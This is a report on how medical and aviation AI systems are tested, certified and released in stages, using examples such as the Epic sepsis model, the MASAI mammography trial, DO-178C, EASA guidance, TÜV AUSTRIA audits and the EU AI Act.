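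Aviation's usual limit for a catastrophic failure is one per billion flight hours. To demonstrate that a system meets this limit, a thousand aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 340 years. The test would also have to cover the same weather, routes and faults as real service, and the manufacturer could not change the software during the test, because the earlier hours would then have been flown with a different product.

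Aircraft engineers combine tests with analysis to establish very low failure rates. If three flight computers each fail once in 1,000 hours, and their failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is easy to measure, but independence is hard to show, so engineers look for shared causes of failure, such as a common power supply, and rely on strict development rules for the software.

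This method is difficult to apply to machine learning. Three models trained on similar data may all fail to recognise the same unusual object, in which case the second and third add almost no protection. A safeguard that works differently is more useful, such as a simple rule that stops a vehicle when a separate sensor detects something in its path. The evaluator can then test the model to a failure rate that is practical to measure and assess the safeguard's reliability separately.

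Much medical AI does not need failure rates as low as aviation's. A screening system that misses 10% of cancers could still be better than current practice, and ordinary studies can measure that. The rule of three matters more for products that act without human supervision or talk to millions of people.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known performance claim to fail an outside test concerned a model that scored hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 15 minutes. Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018 and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it.

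In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations. They found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they used, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right.

Malcom, in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, reports one researcher's explanation that Epic and the Michigan team had used different ground truths. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore learning to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

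The first version of the sepsis model included antibiotics among its inputs, so some of its apparent ability to predict sepsis came from doctors who already suspected an infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) supports this explanation. It reports a later test in which a sepsis model restricted to data from before patients received tests or treatment was no more accurate than a coin toss.

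Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the first version at every site. But to catch 60% of cases, one site needed an alert threshold of 14 out of 100 and another needed 37, so a threshold copied from another hospital could produce far too many alerts or far too few. Even with the threshold set for each site, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The test also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site, because those patients developed sepsis within an hour of evaluation beginning and had no blood count yet.

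Measured performance also depends heavily on how scores are counted. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version on 31,951 hospitalisations. The AUROC was 0.86 when they took each patient's highest score before sepsis began, and 0.62 when they counted every score separately. The first figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants to know whether the model will flag a patient at some point during the stay, and the second to a nurse deciding whether a particular alert deserves attention.

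The first version is still in use, and Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 organisations had it in August 2025. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled the external tests of that version and found an AUROC of 0.65, with individual results from 0.54 to 0.72. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic replied that the review mostly covered first-generation models and that it already advises customers to validate models locally. Local validation is sensible, but relying on it leaves each hospital to do work that nobody had done before the first version went on sale.

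### What makers of authorised devices have published

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence on every AI medical device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They searched the medical literature for studies of patient outcomes, collected the trial registrations cited in the FDA's public device summaries, and then looked for papers reporting those trials.

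The review linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices, or 2.5%, to a registered trial. Twelve of the trials had posted results, twelve had a peer-reviewed publication, and three measured outcomes that patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices and three of the trials. Nine of the 34 trials enrolled fewer than 100 people, and nine reported results by subgroup. The review describes the trials as prospective, meaning that they collect new data according to a plan, but its breakdown lists four as retrospective.

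These figures measure only public evidence, and makers may have done more testing than they published. The search could also miss a trial that a device's FDA summary did not cite. The review had no comparison group of devices without AI, so it cannot show that AI devices are worse than the rest of the industry.

*FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 68.6% of device applications reported an analysis of existing clinical data and 8.6% reported a formal clinical trial. The remaining 22.8% reported no clinical testing and relied on similarity to an earlier device. So most makers of these devices had checked accuracy on old cases, but few had studied what happened when doctors used the product on new patients.

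### A randomised trial of AI in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial is an example of stronger evidence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists, depending on the risk it estimated, and marked suspicious areas for them.

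The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The researchers decided in advance that the AI group would pass if its rate was no more than 20% above the control group's. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, just inside the limit of 1.20. The trial therefore showed that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, but did not establish that it was better.

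Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sánchez adds that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The researchers tested the radiologists and the software together under ordinary working conditions, so these results apply directly to a screening programme like Sweden's.

The benefit of the higher sensitivity is uncertain. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the control group, so screening with AI found about 75 extra cancers. But the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have surfaced within two years. Finding them early may save lives later, or some may never have caused harm, and the women were treated unnecessarily. The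 trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or this kind of overdiagnosis.

Even this very large trial had limited precision. The AI group had roughly 420 cancers, and the confidence interval for its sensitivity extended about 4 percentage points on either side of the estimate, close to what the sample-size formula predicts. Final results appeared almost five years after the first woman enrolled.

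### Exams for generative AI

A trial like MASAI suits a system with a single task. Generative AI takes open-ended inputs, so the FDA suggests in its August 2026 discussion paper an approach closer to the way medicine tests doctors, who qualify without facing every case they might meet. Eglovitch notes that the maker would have to test the finished product as users will encounter it, and could not rely on results for the foundation model alone.

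Under this competency-based approach, the maker would begin with benchmarking, a large set of tests that involve no patient care. Innolitics lists ten areas to test, and the maker would choose among them based on the product's use and risk. They include recognising emergencies, staying within the product's intended scope, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses, and giving consistent answers when a user rephrases a question. If the product carries out tasks itself, the maker would also test whether it stops for human approval before an irreversible step.

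Clinical confirmation would follow. The FDA describes five methods, in order of increasing rigour:

- running the product on records of real patients
- "shadow deployment", in which it runs in a working clinic but nobody treating patients sees its output
- conversations with actors trained to play patients
- having clinicians judge its answers in real cases
- a prospective clinical study, which could be a randomised trial

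The FDA would not require a prospective study of every product. Where a question has no single right answer, the product could be compared with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a typical clinician.

Benchmarking is quick, since a maker can run 30,000 simulated conversations in the time it takes to recruit a handful of patients. If all 30,000 simulate heart attacks and the chatbot correctly sends every patient to hospital, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 1 in 10,000, provided the conversations are independent. If they are rewordings of 100 original cases, the evidence is closer to 100 trials, which supports a limit of only about 3 in 100. Real patients also leave out symptoms, misspell them or mention them last, which the simulations may not reflect.

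Another weakness of published benchmarks is that their questions may have ended up in the model's training data. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) concludes that fixed-answer benchmarks are a necessary start but insufficient for validating real-world performance. Most of these researchers work for Google, which sells such models, so they had little reason to understate what benchmarks can prove. They recommend adding expert review and automated grading by a second model. The FDA would expect such a grader to be as independent of the maker as a human expert. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency is also asking whether outside organisations should maintain the test data, which would make it easier to keep the questions secret.

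Passing an exam is weaker evidence of competence for a language model than for a doctor. An exam tests a small part of a doctor's knowledge, and examiners can infer the rest because people who pass have had similar training and tend to make similar kinds of mistakes. A language model may answer a specialist's question correctly and fail an easy one. New doctors also work under supervision for years after their exams. For AI systems, shadow deployment and clinician review would partly replace that supervision if the FDA required enough of them, but Covington points out that formal guidance could be years away.

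### Whether to require outcome trials

Abulibdeh and colleagues want the FDA to require more evidence. They propose testing a system on diverse existing data before clearance, studying it prospectively in at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and afterwards running a trial at several centres with at least 2,000 people to measure outcomes such as death or serious illness.

The main argument for outcome trials is that an accurate system helps patients only if doctors notice and believe its alerts, an effective treatment exists, and the extra alerts don't distract staff from other patients. Accuracy studies don't test any of these conditions. Drug makers have to show that patients benefit, and supporters of outcome trials argue that diagnostic software should meet the same standard because a wrong diagnosis is just as harmful when software causes it.

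The proposed numbers are less convincing. The review defends the threshold of 500 partly by noting that most existing trials fall below it, but that doesn't show that 500 is enough. The figure of 2,000 is far too low for some products. At the rates in the Swedish trial, 2,000 women would have only three or four interval cancers. In Wong and colleagues' data, between 7% and 13% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. A trial of 2,000 such patients could reliably detect a fall in deaths from 10% to about 6.5%, which is a larger benefit than most alert systems are likely to deliver. Because only about 3% of the encounters in that study involved sepsis, finding those patients would mean monitoring some 60,000 hospital visits. The right trial size depends on how common the outcome is and how small a benefit is worth detecting.

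Trials of that size are expensive, and a small company may run out of money before it sells anything. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps makers obtain FDA clearance, argues that a study before sale tests one version of a product at one moment, and that monitoring after release would find more faults for less money. The point about versions is strong. Epic replaced its sepsis model four years after releasing it, so a five-year trial of the original would have reported on an obsolete product. Delay also harms patients if the product works. A screening programme that waited for MASAI's final results went without the reduction in workload for years, even though an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had already found no sign that AI reduced cancer detection.

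Monitoring after release is a poor substitute for evidence gathered beforehand when nobody can tell what would have happened without the product. If a hospital installs a sepsis alert and deaths fall, the cause may be the alert, a milder flu season or a new antibiotic policy. A randomised trial can separate these explanations, but it is much harder to run once every hospital has the alert.

A reasonable rule would require outcome trials where better detection might not improve health. It would cover screening of healthy people, which can lead to overdiagnosis, as well as alert systems that add to the work of busy staff and products that treat patients without a doctor's approval. Where doctors already know that faster diagnosis saves lives, a study showing that the software speeds up correct treatment may be enough. Sánchez cites a trial at four stroke centres in which software that detected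 blocked arteries brought treatment forward by about 11 minutes. The trial included only 243 treated patients, probably far fewer than it would have needed to detect a difference in deaths or disability.

Makers could also share the cost of outcome trials. The first product of a new type could go through a trial, and makers of later ones could show that doctors are at least as accurate with them as with an earlier product on the same secret test data. This would resemble the 510(k) route, except that the chain of comparisons would begin with a product known to help patients. The first maker would still pay for evidence that benefits its competitors. Abulibdeh and colleagues observe that US insurers cover cleared devices even without evidence that they improve outcomes. At present, then, the first maker would gain little by running the trial. If insurers paid more for products with outcome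 evidence, the first maker could recover some of the cost.

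## Passing an independent assessment

Besides a good test score, a maker has to show an assessor that it looked for the right dangers and that its way of working will keep later copies and versions safe. The maker writes most of the records the assessor reads, so much of the assessor's job is looking for what is missing from them.

### What an assessor examines

Assessors often start with the hazard analysis, the maker's list of ways the product could hurt someone. For each hazard, the maker records the severity, the likely causes and the measure meant to prevent it. For software that reads mammograms, the list would include missed cancers, results filed under the wrong patient's name, and an overnight server failure that leaves the morning's scans unread without staff realizing. An accuracy test would not reveal either of the last two. Assessors look for hazards the maker left out and for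 measures that are unlikely to work, such as a line in the manual telling radiologists to stay alert.

The quality system is the company's procedures for designing, buying, testing and changing things, and for handling complaints. An assessor might check that staff follow them by tracing one hospital's complaint through the files to see who tried to reproduce the fault and who decided it needed no correction.

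Assessing an AI system also requires data records, which should show where each training and test example came from, who labelled it and what the developers removed. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes mistakes found by auditors at TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company. Some developers had put images from the same video into both the training and the test data, so the test partly measured how well the system had memorised its training data. Others had used data only from German-speaking countries for a product they meant to sell across Europe, or had simulated difficult conditions with image filters instead of photographing them. Mistakes like these can inflate a test score, and nobody could detect them from the score alone.

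### An assurance case for a diagnostic tool

An assurance case is a structured argument that connects evidence to a safety claim. The maker starts with one overall claim and divides it into smaller ones until a test, an analysis or a record can support each one. Researchers have published templates for AI, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites examples for deep neural networks and self-driving cars.

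Suppose a screening programme wants to replace the second of its two radiologists with software. The maker's overall claim might be that, for women aged 50 to 69 at routine screening, the new arrangement misses no more cancers than two radiologists do. Part of the case could look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The software finds at least as many cancers as a second radiologist | Test on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data | All the hospitals use the same brand of scanner |
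| The remaining radiologist catches enough of the software's misses | Study of radiologists working with the software | Participants knew they were being watched |
| The software reads only suitable images | It rejects scans from untested machines and logs each rejection | A scanner update changes the images but not the machine's model name |
| A breakdown does not leave scans unread | Drill in which staff switch the software off | The programme has since let its spare radiologists go |

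The second row is probably the weakest. In the small British experiment described earlier, radiologists using the software's prompts caught far fewer of the cancers the software had missed than they did unaided. A maker that counts the radiologist as a safeguard therefore needs a study with its own product, or a procedure in which the radiologist records an opinion before seeing the software's output.

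A checklist can only cover dangers that its writers foresaw, whereas an assurance case requires the maker to explain why its evidence supports the claim for this particular product. The drawback is that the writer of the case knows the conclusion in advance. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although contractors had already completed a safety case for the aircraft type. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, and had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved. An assessor who reads only the argument can make the same mistake. It helps if the assessor also asks for evidence against the claim, including failed tests and objections from the maker's own staff.

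### How DO-178C ties code to requirements

Aviation has a more prescriptive method for software. Under DO-178C, the standard that both American and European regulators accept, developers write software requirements based on what the aircraft needs. They break these down into detailed requirements, write code for each, and test the code against them. They also record the links between requirements, code and tests in both directions, so that they can find any requirement that lacks code or a test and any code that no requirement calls for.

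The amount of work depends on what would happen if the software failed. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) gives how many objectives there are at each level and how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Required test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition shown to affect the decision by itself |
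| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision tested both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement run at least once |
| D | Minor | 26 | No coverage analysis |
| E | None | 0 | None |

Suppose a warning must sound when the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up. At Level C, one test in which the warning sounds could be enough to run every statement. Level B also needs a test in which it stays silent. Level A needs at least three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the altitude condition false, and one with only the gear condition false. If a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the Level A tests would certainly expose the mistake.

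*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no commercial air crash on record has been blamed on a failure of software certified under DO-178C. That record is impressive, but the claim is narrow because certification shows only that software does what its requirements specify. The requirements themselves can be wrong, as they were on the Boeing 737 MAX.

### The links that break for a learned model

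Some of this method still works for machine learning. Engineers can write requirements for the whole system, grade its failures and test it. They can also apply DO-178C to the ordinary code that runs a trained model on the aircraft. But Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that engineers cannot trace a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, to requirements because they cannot interpret individual weights. They also cannot spot a weight that serves no legitimate purpose, as they could with a stray line of code.

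Coverage analysis also loses its value for neural networks, because every input exercises all of the neurons to some degree. A single test can achieve 100% coverage while providing almost no information about how the network handles other inputs.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) adds that a model may give different outputs for identical inputs, which defeats tests that rely on repeatability. This is a problem for language models that choose words partly at random. It matters less for the small, fixed networks that aircraft makers are proposing, which will normally give the same answer to the same input. Tests of these networks are easy to repeat, but a correct answer to one input is weak evidence that the network will handle a different input correctly.

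### Proposed substitutes

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) developed the most detailed alternative. This approach begins with an operating domain, a description of the conditions in which the system may work. A runway detector's domain might specify daylight, visibility above 5 km and paved runways of a certain width. The developer turns that description into data requirements, such as how many images of wet runways at dusk it needs and how accurate the labels must be.

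It is hard to turn assumptions about the whole system into specifications for a neural network. EASA gives developers only limited guidance on how to do this, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). A developer can list weather and runway types but may not think of the shadow of a control tower.

EASA calls the next part learning assurance, meaning planned work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on new data. One of its objectives calls for a numerical bound on how much worse the model could do on new data. If a developer tests a finished model on n independent examples, a standard result in statistics puts its true error rate, with 95% confidence, no higher than

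measured error rate + √(ln 20 / 2n)

With 10,000 examples, the added margin is about 1.2 percentage points. That is small enough for a system that is allowed to be wrong 5% of the time, but far too large for one that must fail less than once in a million uses. The result also assumes that new data resemble the test data, so it depends on the operating domain being defined correctly.

Learning assurance leaves some risk, so developers can add runtime limits and an independent backup. A runtime limit is a simple check, written in ordinary code, that rejects an input outside the operating domain or an output outside a safe range. When a check rejects something, the backup takes over. Engineers can certify both under DO-178C, provided that the backup doesn't depend on the same sensor as the model or make the same mistakes.

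*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes an unusually strong check for a neural network that stands in for a large lookup table. The developer runs the network on every entry in the table and stores each case in which the two disagree, so that the aircraft can use the table's answer there. No statistical argument is necessary because every entry is tested. But the method needs a complete table of correct answers, which nobody could build for a camera, because the number of possible grey images of only 100 by 100 pixels has about 24,000 digits.

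### Where the aviation rules stand

EASA's concept paper of March 2024 limits the use of these substitutes for now. The agency will initially accept models trained on labelled data only where a failure would be no worse than major, the equivalent of Levels C and D. It will accept models that learn from unlabelled data only at Level D. In June, EASA (2026) proposed a new issue of the paper that would extend the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to systems that operate with no human present.

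Concept papers are guidance, and the binding rules are at an earlier stage. EASA's first proposal for detailed specifications, NPA 2025-07, dates from 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026) and covers systems that assist people or work with them. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), comments closed in March 2026, and the agency still had to respond to them in September. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to particular parts of aviation.

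Industry is writing its own standard, which SAE International, an American engineering body, calls ARP6983 and its European counterpart EUROCAE calls ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the joint committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked examples are due in mid-2027. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition will cover only Levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for the two highest levels.

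The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. Its best-documented case is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing a slower conventional algorithm. The network is Level D software because the pilot can ignore a bad suggestion. Collins documented the operating domain, the training data and the test results, and the FAA agreed on a way to show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, conclude that existing processes can certify new machine-learning algorithms if applicants supply strong enough evidence. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one low-risk project. Approval of an advisory tool is evidence that regulators and makers can agree on documentation for machine learning, but it provides little evidence about software that flies the aircraft.

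The FAA also worries that ARP6983 focuses on how developers build a model and doesn't cover the finished model enough. This is a good objection. With ordinary software, a careful process is strong evidence because engineers can check that each step preserves the requirements. They can't check training this way, so a team could follow every procedure and still produce a model that fails dangerously in some situations. Testing the finished model isn't enough either when failures must be extremely rare, so an assessor needs evidence from both the development process and the tests.

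### The TÜV AUSTRIA catalogue

TÜV AUSTRIA has built a certificate around statistical tests of the finished model. It began work on its audit catalogue with Johannes Kepler University Linz in 2019. Developers must define precisely where the system will be used and how to draw a random sample of cases from that setting. They must also set minimum performance levels based on the risks. Auditors then check whether the system meets those levels on independent samples, allowing for chance.

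Schweighofer and colleagues use an example to show why the sampling plan matters. Software checks painted metal parts for scratches, and 80% of the parts are blue and 20% are red. On a simple random sample, the software could score 80% by getting every blue part right and every red part wrong. If the sample contains equal numbers of each colour, a score of 80% means the software is right on at least 60% of the red parts. A buyer who knows only the score cannot tell whether the software fails on every red part or is right on most of them.

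The catalogue's functional requirements have 13 sections, which also cover data collection, monitoring and what happens when the system receives an unexpected input. Some of the auditors' findings are basic, such as that a developer didn't need machine learning because a few rules from an expert would have been enough.

*Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), which promotes the approach, called this the only commercial AI certificate at the time that covered the quality of the final product as well as its development. TÜV AUSTRIA has a commercial interest in that claim. A company that earns the certificate has met the catalogue's criteria but has not passed the assessment that the AI Act requires. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) notes that the original version was for low-risk uses of supervised learning,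 in which a model learns from labelled examples. The method suits a scratch detector very well, but for an open-ended chatbot it is hard even to define a random sample of future conversations.

### Standards and assessors for the AI Act

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust but sets no numerical thresholds. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. The European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a finished standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding part of the law.

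The harmonised standards are late. CEN and CENELEC released the first draft, on quality management, for public comment in October 2025. When the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, it cited the lack of standards and delays in designating assessment bodies. A provider can comply without a harmonised standard, but it then has to convince an assessor that its own interpretation of words such as "appropriate" is good enough, and two assessors may disagree.

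For most of the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, the provider assesses itself. Self-assessment is quick and cheap, and the provider knows the product best. But the person who signs the declaration works for a company that loses money if the system fails the assessment. A notified body is more independent, though the provider still chooses and pays it, and a body known to be strict may lose customers to a more lenient one. But a notified body that does poor work can also lose its designation and face lawsuits.

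Europe may not have enough of these bodies in time. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects that designation under the AI Act can begin only in early 2027, once the EU and its member states have adopted the necessary legislation. That would leave about a year and a half to designate the bodies and assess every affected product before 2 August 2028. Team-NB's members would benefit from a simpler designation process, so they have a reason to stress the danger. But after the EU tightened device law in 2017, a shortage of notified bodies forced it to extend the deadlines for existing products.

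The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 added a list of designation codes to the Act. Each code in Annex XIV stands for a type of AI system, and a notified body may assess only the types for which a member state has designated it. This should stop a body with expertise in one technology from approving one it doesn't understand. The total number of bodies is therefore a poor measure of capacity. If Europe has 20 bodies but only one holds the code a provider needs, that provider must use that body and will probably wait a long time.

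### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. The notified body, TÜV Rheinland of Germany, visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 without discovering the fraud. French inspectors found it in March 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often.

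TÜV Rheinland had announced every visit, so PIP's staff could hide the industrial silicone and prepare false records. The assessors examined the design and the quality system, but did not test implants or look at the company's business records. A German patient argued in court that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law then in force did not generally require notified bodies to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records unless they had evidence that something was wrong. Manufacturers paid their assessors, who therefore had little reason to do more than the law required.

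Under the 2017 device law, notified bodies must inspect manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and test samples of the product. A lead auditor must generally stop auditing a manufacturer after three consecutive years. Member states and the Commission also check the notified bodies more strictly, which contributed to the shortage.

A dishonest AI company could submit one model for assessment and sell another. If the assessor can obtain the product in use, they can detect this by comparing the digital fingerprints of the two model files. A short calculation produces the fingerprint, and any change to the file changes it. This check isn't possible when the product sends its questions to a foundation model on another company's servers, because neither the assessor nor the company selling the product can inspect that model's file. The assessor could instead run a secret set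 of test questions at irregular intervals, although this might miss small changes.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS, the flight-control software behind the two 737 MAX crashes, did what Boeing had specified. It could push the nose down based on a single sensor, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

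The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. During development, Boeing roughly quadrupled MCAS's power to move the tail at low speed. A panel of regulators from several countries found in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about the system to assess it independently, partly because the information was scattered across many documents. The FAA therefore approved a safety argument whose main assumption had failed in Boeing's own simulator.

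Boeing also had strong reasons to present MCAS as a minor change. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. The Boeing employees who did delegated work for the FAA were supposed to represent the regulator, but Boeing controlled their pay and careers. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of those who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

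Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once per event, and pilots now train for its failure in a simulator. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about such systems. It also gave the FAA a role in choosing the employees who do delegated certification work, and prohibited interference with them. The FAA can no longer delegate the certification of certain critical features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react.

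Surprise inspections of the kind adopted after PIP would do little about a fault like Boeing's in an AI system, because Boeing's factories were building what the designers had specified. The assessor needs to see each change in what the system can do and to test for itself the assumption that a person will step in. The AI Act gives notified bodies some of the necessary powers. They can obtain the provider's training and test data, must run their own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory, and can ask for access to the model once they have exhausted other means of checking. To use those powers, they need staff who can build tests the provider has not seen, and such staff are likely to be scarcer than auditors who can check a quality system.

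## Releasing in stages

A regulator that still has doubts about an AI system after assessing it can first allow small-scale, closely supervised use, then widen the permission as results come in. Some regulators already do this with driverless cars, and a maker or hospital can do it on its own initiative. Each step needs a gate, a result set in advance that the system must achieve before the next step begins. Without gates, a trial can grow simply because staff have got used to the software.

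### From silent running to general release

For software that decides whether to renew repeat prescriptions, for example, the first stage is shadow deployment. The software logs a decision on each request that a clinic's doctors receive, but the doctors don't see it. Patients face no new medical risk, though another company may now handle their data. The maker learns how well the software handles real records, which are messier than test data, and how often it disagrees with the doctors. Independent doctors should review the disagreements, since the software may be right in some of them. If they find no serious errors in a large enough sample, the software can move to the next stage. Shadow deployment can't show how doctors will respond to the software's advice, because they never see it.

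In the second step, doctors see each recommendation and approve or reject it before it takes effect. A patient can now be harmed if the software is wrong and the doctor doesn't notice. Before the next step, the evaluator needs to know how often the software makes a serious error and what share of those errors the doctors catch. Counting only the errors that reach patients would make the software look safer than it will be when doctors check less of its work.

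The maker then adds a few clinics with different patients, record systems and staffing, to find out whether the first clinic's results depended on conditions there. More patients are at risk, but the maker can still phone every clinic and have the software switched off. If the clinics draw lots to decide which start first, those still waiting serve as a comparison group. Each clinic should meet the pass mark on its own, since a good average can hide a clinic where the software does badly.

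In the next stage, partial autonomy, the software renews straightforward prescriptions on its own and passes the rest to a doctor. Reviewers check a sample afterwards, so an error can now reach a patient before anyone has seen it. To find out whether the software hands over the right cases, evaluators need to sample both the cases it kept and those it passed on. General release should also depend on patients' health outcomes, because a doctor and the software can agree on a wrong decision.

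Very rare failures may appear only after general release, when a single fault can affect patients in hundreds of clinics before anyone realizes the cases are related. The regulator should therefore keep the power to send a product back to an earlier stage.

### How many errors the next step could produce

To calculate how many serious errors it should be prepared for, a regulator can multiply the upper limit from the rule of three by the size of the next step.

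| Cases so far without a serious error | Upper limit on the rate | Cases in the next step | Serious errors if the true rate is at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 3,000 | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30,000 | 30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 100 |

If n cases have gone by without a serious error and the next step has N cases, the last column is 3N/n. It therefore depends on how large the next step is relative to the number of cases already completed. A regulator willing to risk about six serious errors per step could let each step be twice as large as all the earlier ones together. Starting from 300 cases, the release would need five more steps to pass 30,000, compared with two in the table.

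The true rate will usually be below the limit, and the regulator can also stop a step at the first serious error. At a rate of 1%, that error would come after about 100 cases on average. But the software keeps handling requests until somebody notices the error. If the clinics handle 100 requests a day and nobody notices for 30 days, the software will process another 3,000 requests and make about 30 more serious errors.

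Having doctors check every output reduces the harm, but perhaps less than one would expect. If they caught only 39% of the software's serious errors, as radiologists did with missed cancers in the small British experiment, they would let 18 of every 30 through.

### Where the comparison with drug trials fails

These steps resemble the phases of a drug trial, but software has two advantages over a drug. Its maker can test it silently, without anyone acting on its output, and can switch it off in minutes, whereas a drug already taken stays in the body.

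The comparison with drug trials also fails because software changes between stages. A drug in phase 3 normally contains the same active ingredient as it did in phase 1, while software makers fix faults as they find them. By general release, the results may come from five versions of the product, and the 300 clean cases at the start may be weak evidence about the fifth. Strictly, the count of clean cases should restart at zero after each update. But insisting on this would discourage makers from fixing faults, so regulators have to decide which earlier results still apply.

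Software's performance also varies more between sites and can depend on whether a doctor or a nurse reads the output, so later steps need more sites as well as more patients.

Finally, software has no equivalent of a drug's dose. Phase 1 researchers raise the dose gradually, so they often see mild side effects before severe ones appear. A maker can limit the number of users or the software's independence, but neither limit makes a wrong recommendation less severe. If the software renews a prescription that is dangerous for a particular patient, the harm to that patient is the same in a 50-person pilot as after general release.

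### The UK's AI Airlock

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised setting in which companies and regulators try out new products, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs one for medical AI, called the AI Airlock. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* says the first round drew 40 applications, of which five went forward and four finished. The second round ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and took seven of 51 applicants, according to its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). Four of the seven took part only in workshops where experts worked through scenarios. The programme mainly aims to find out where device rules are unclear, so finishing it does not give a company permission to sell its product.

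The most useful result came from TORTUS, which listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. The company tested two safeguards offline and then in a silent run on real consultations. One removed invented content and worked in both settings. The other, meant to stop users from manipulating the system into tasks outside its intended purpose, worked well offline but made no significant difference in real consultations because the doctors weren't trying to manipulate the system.

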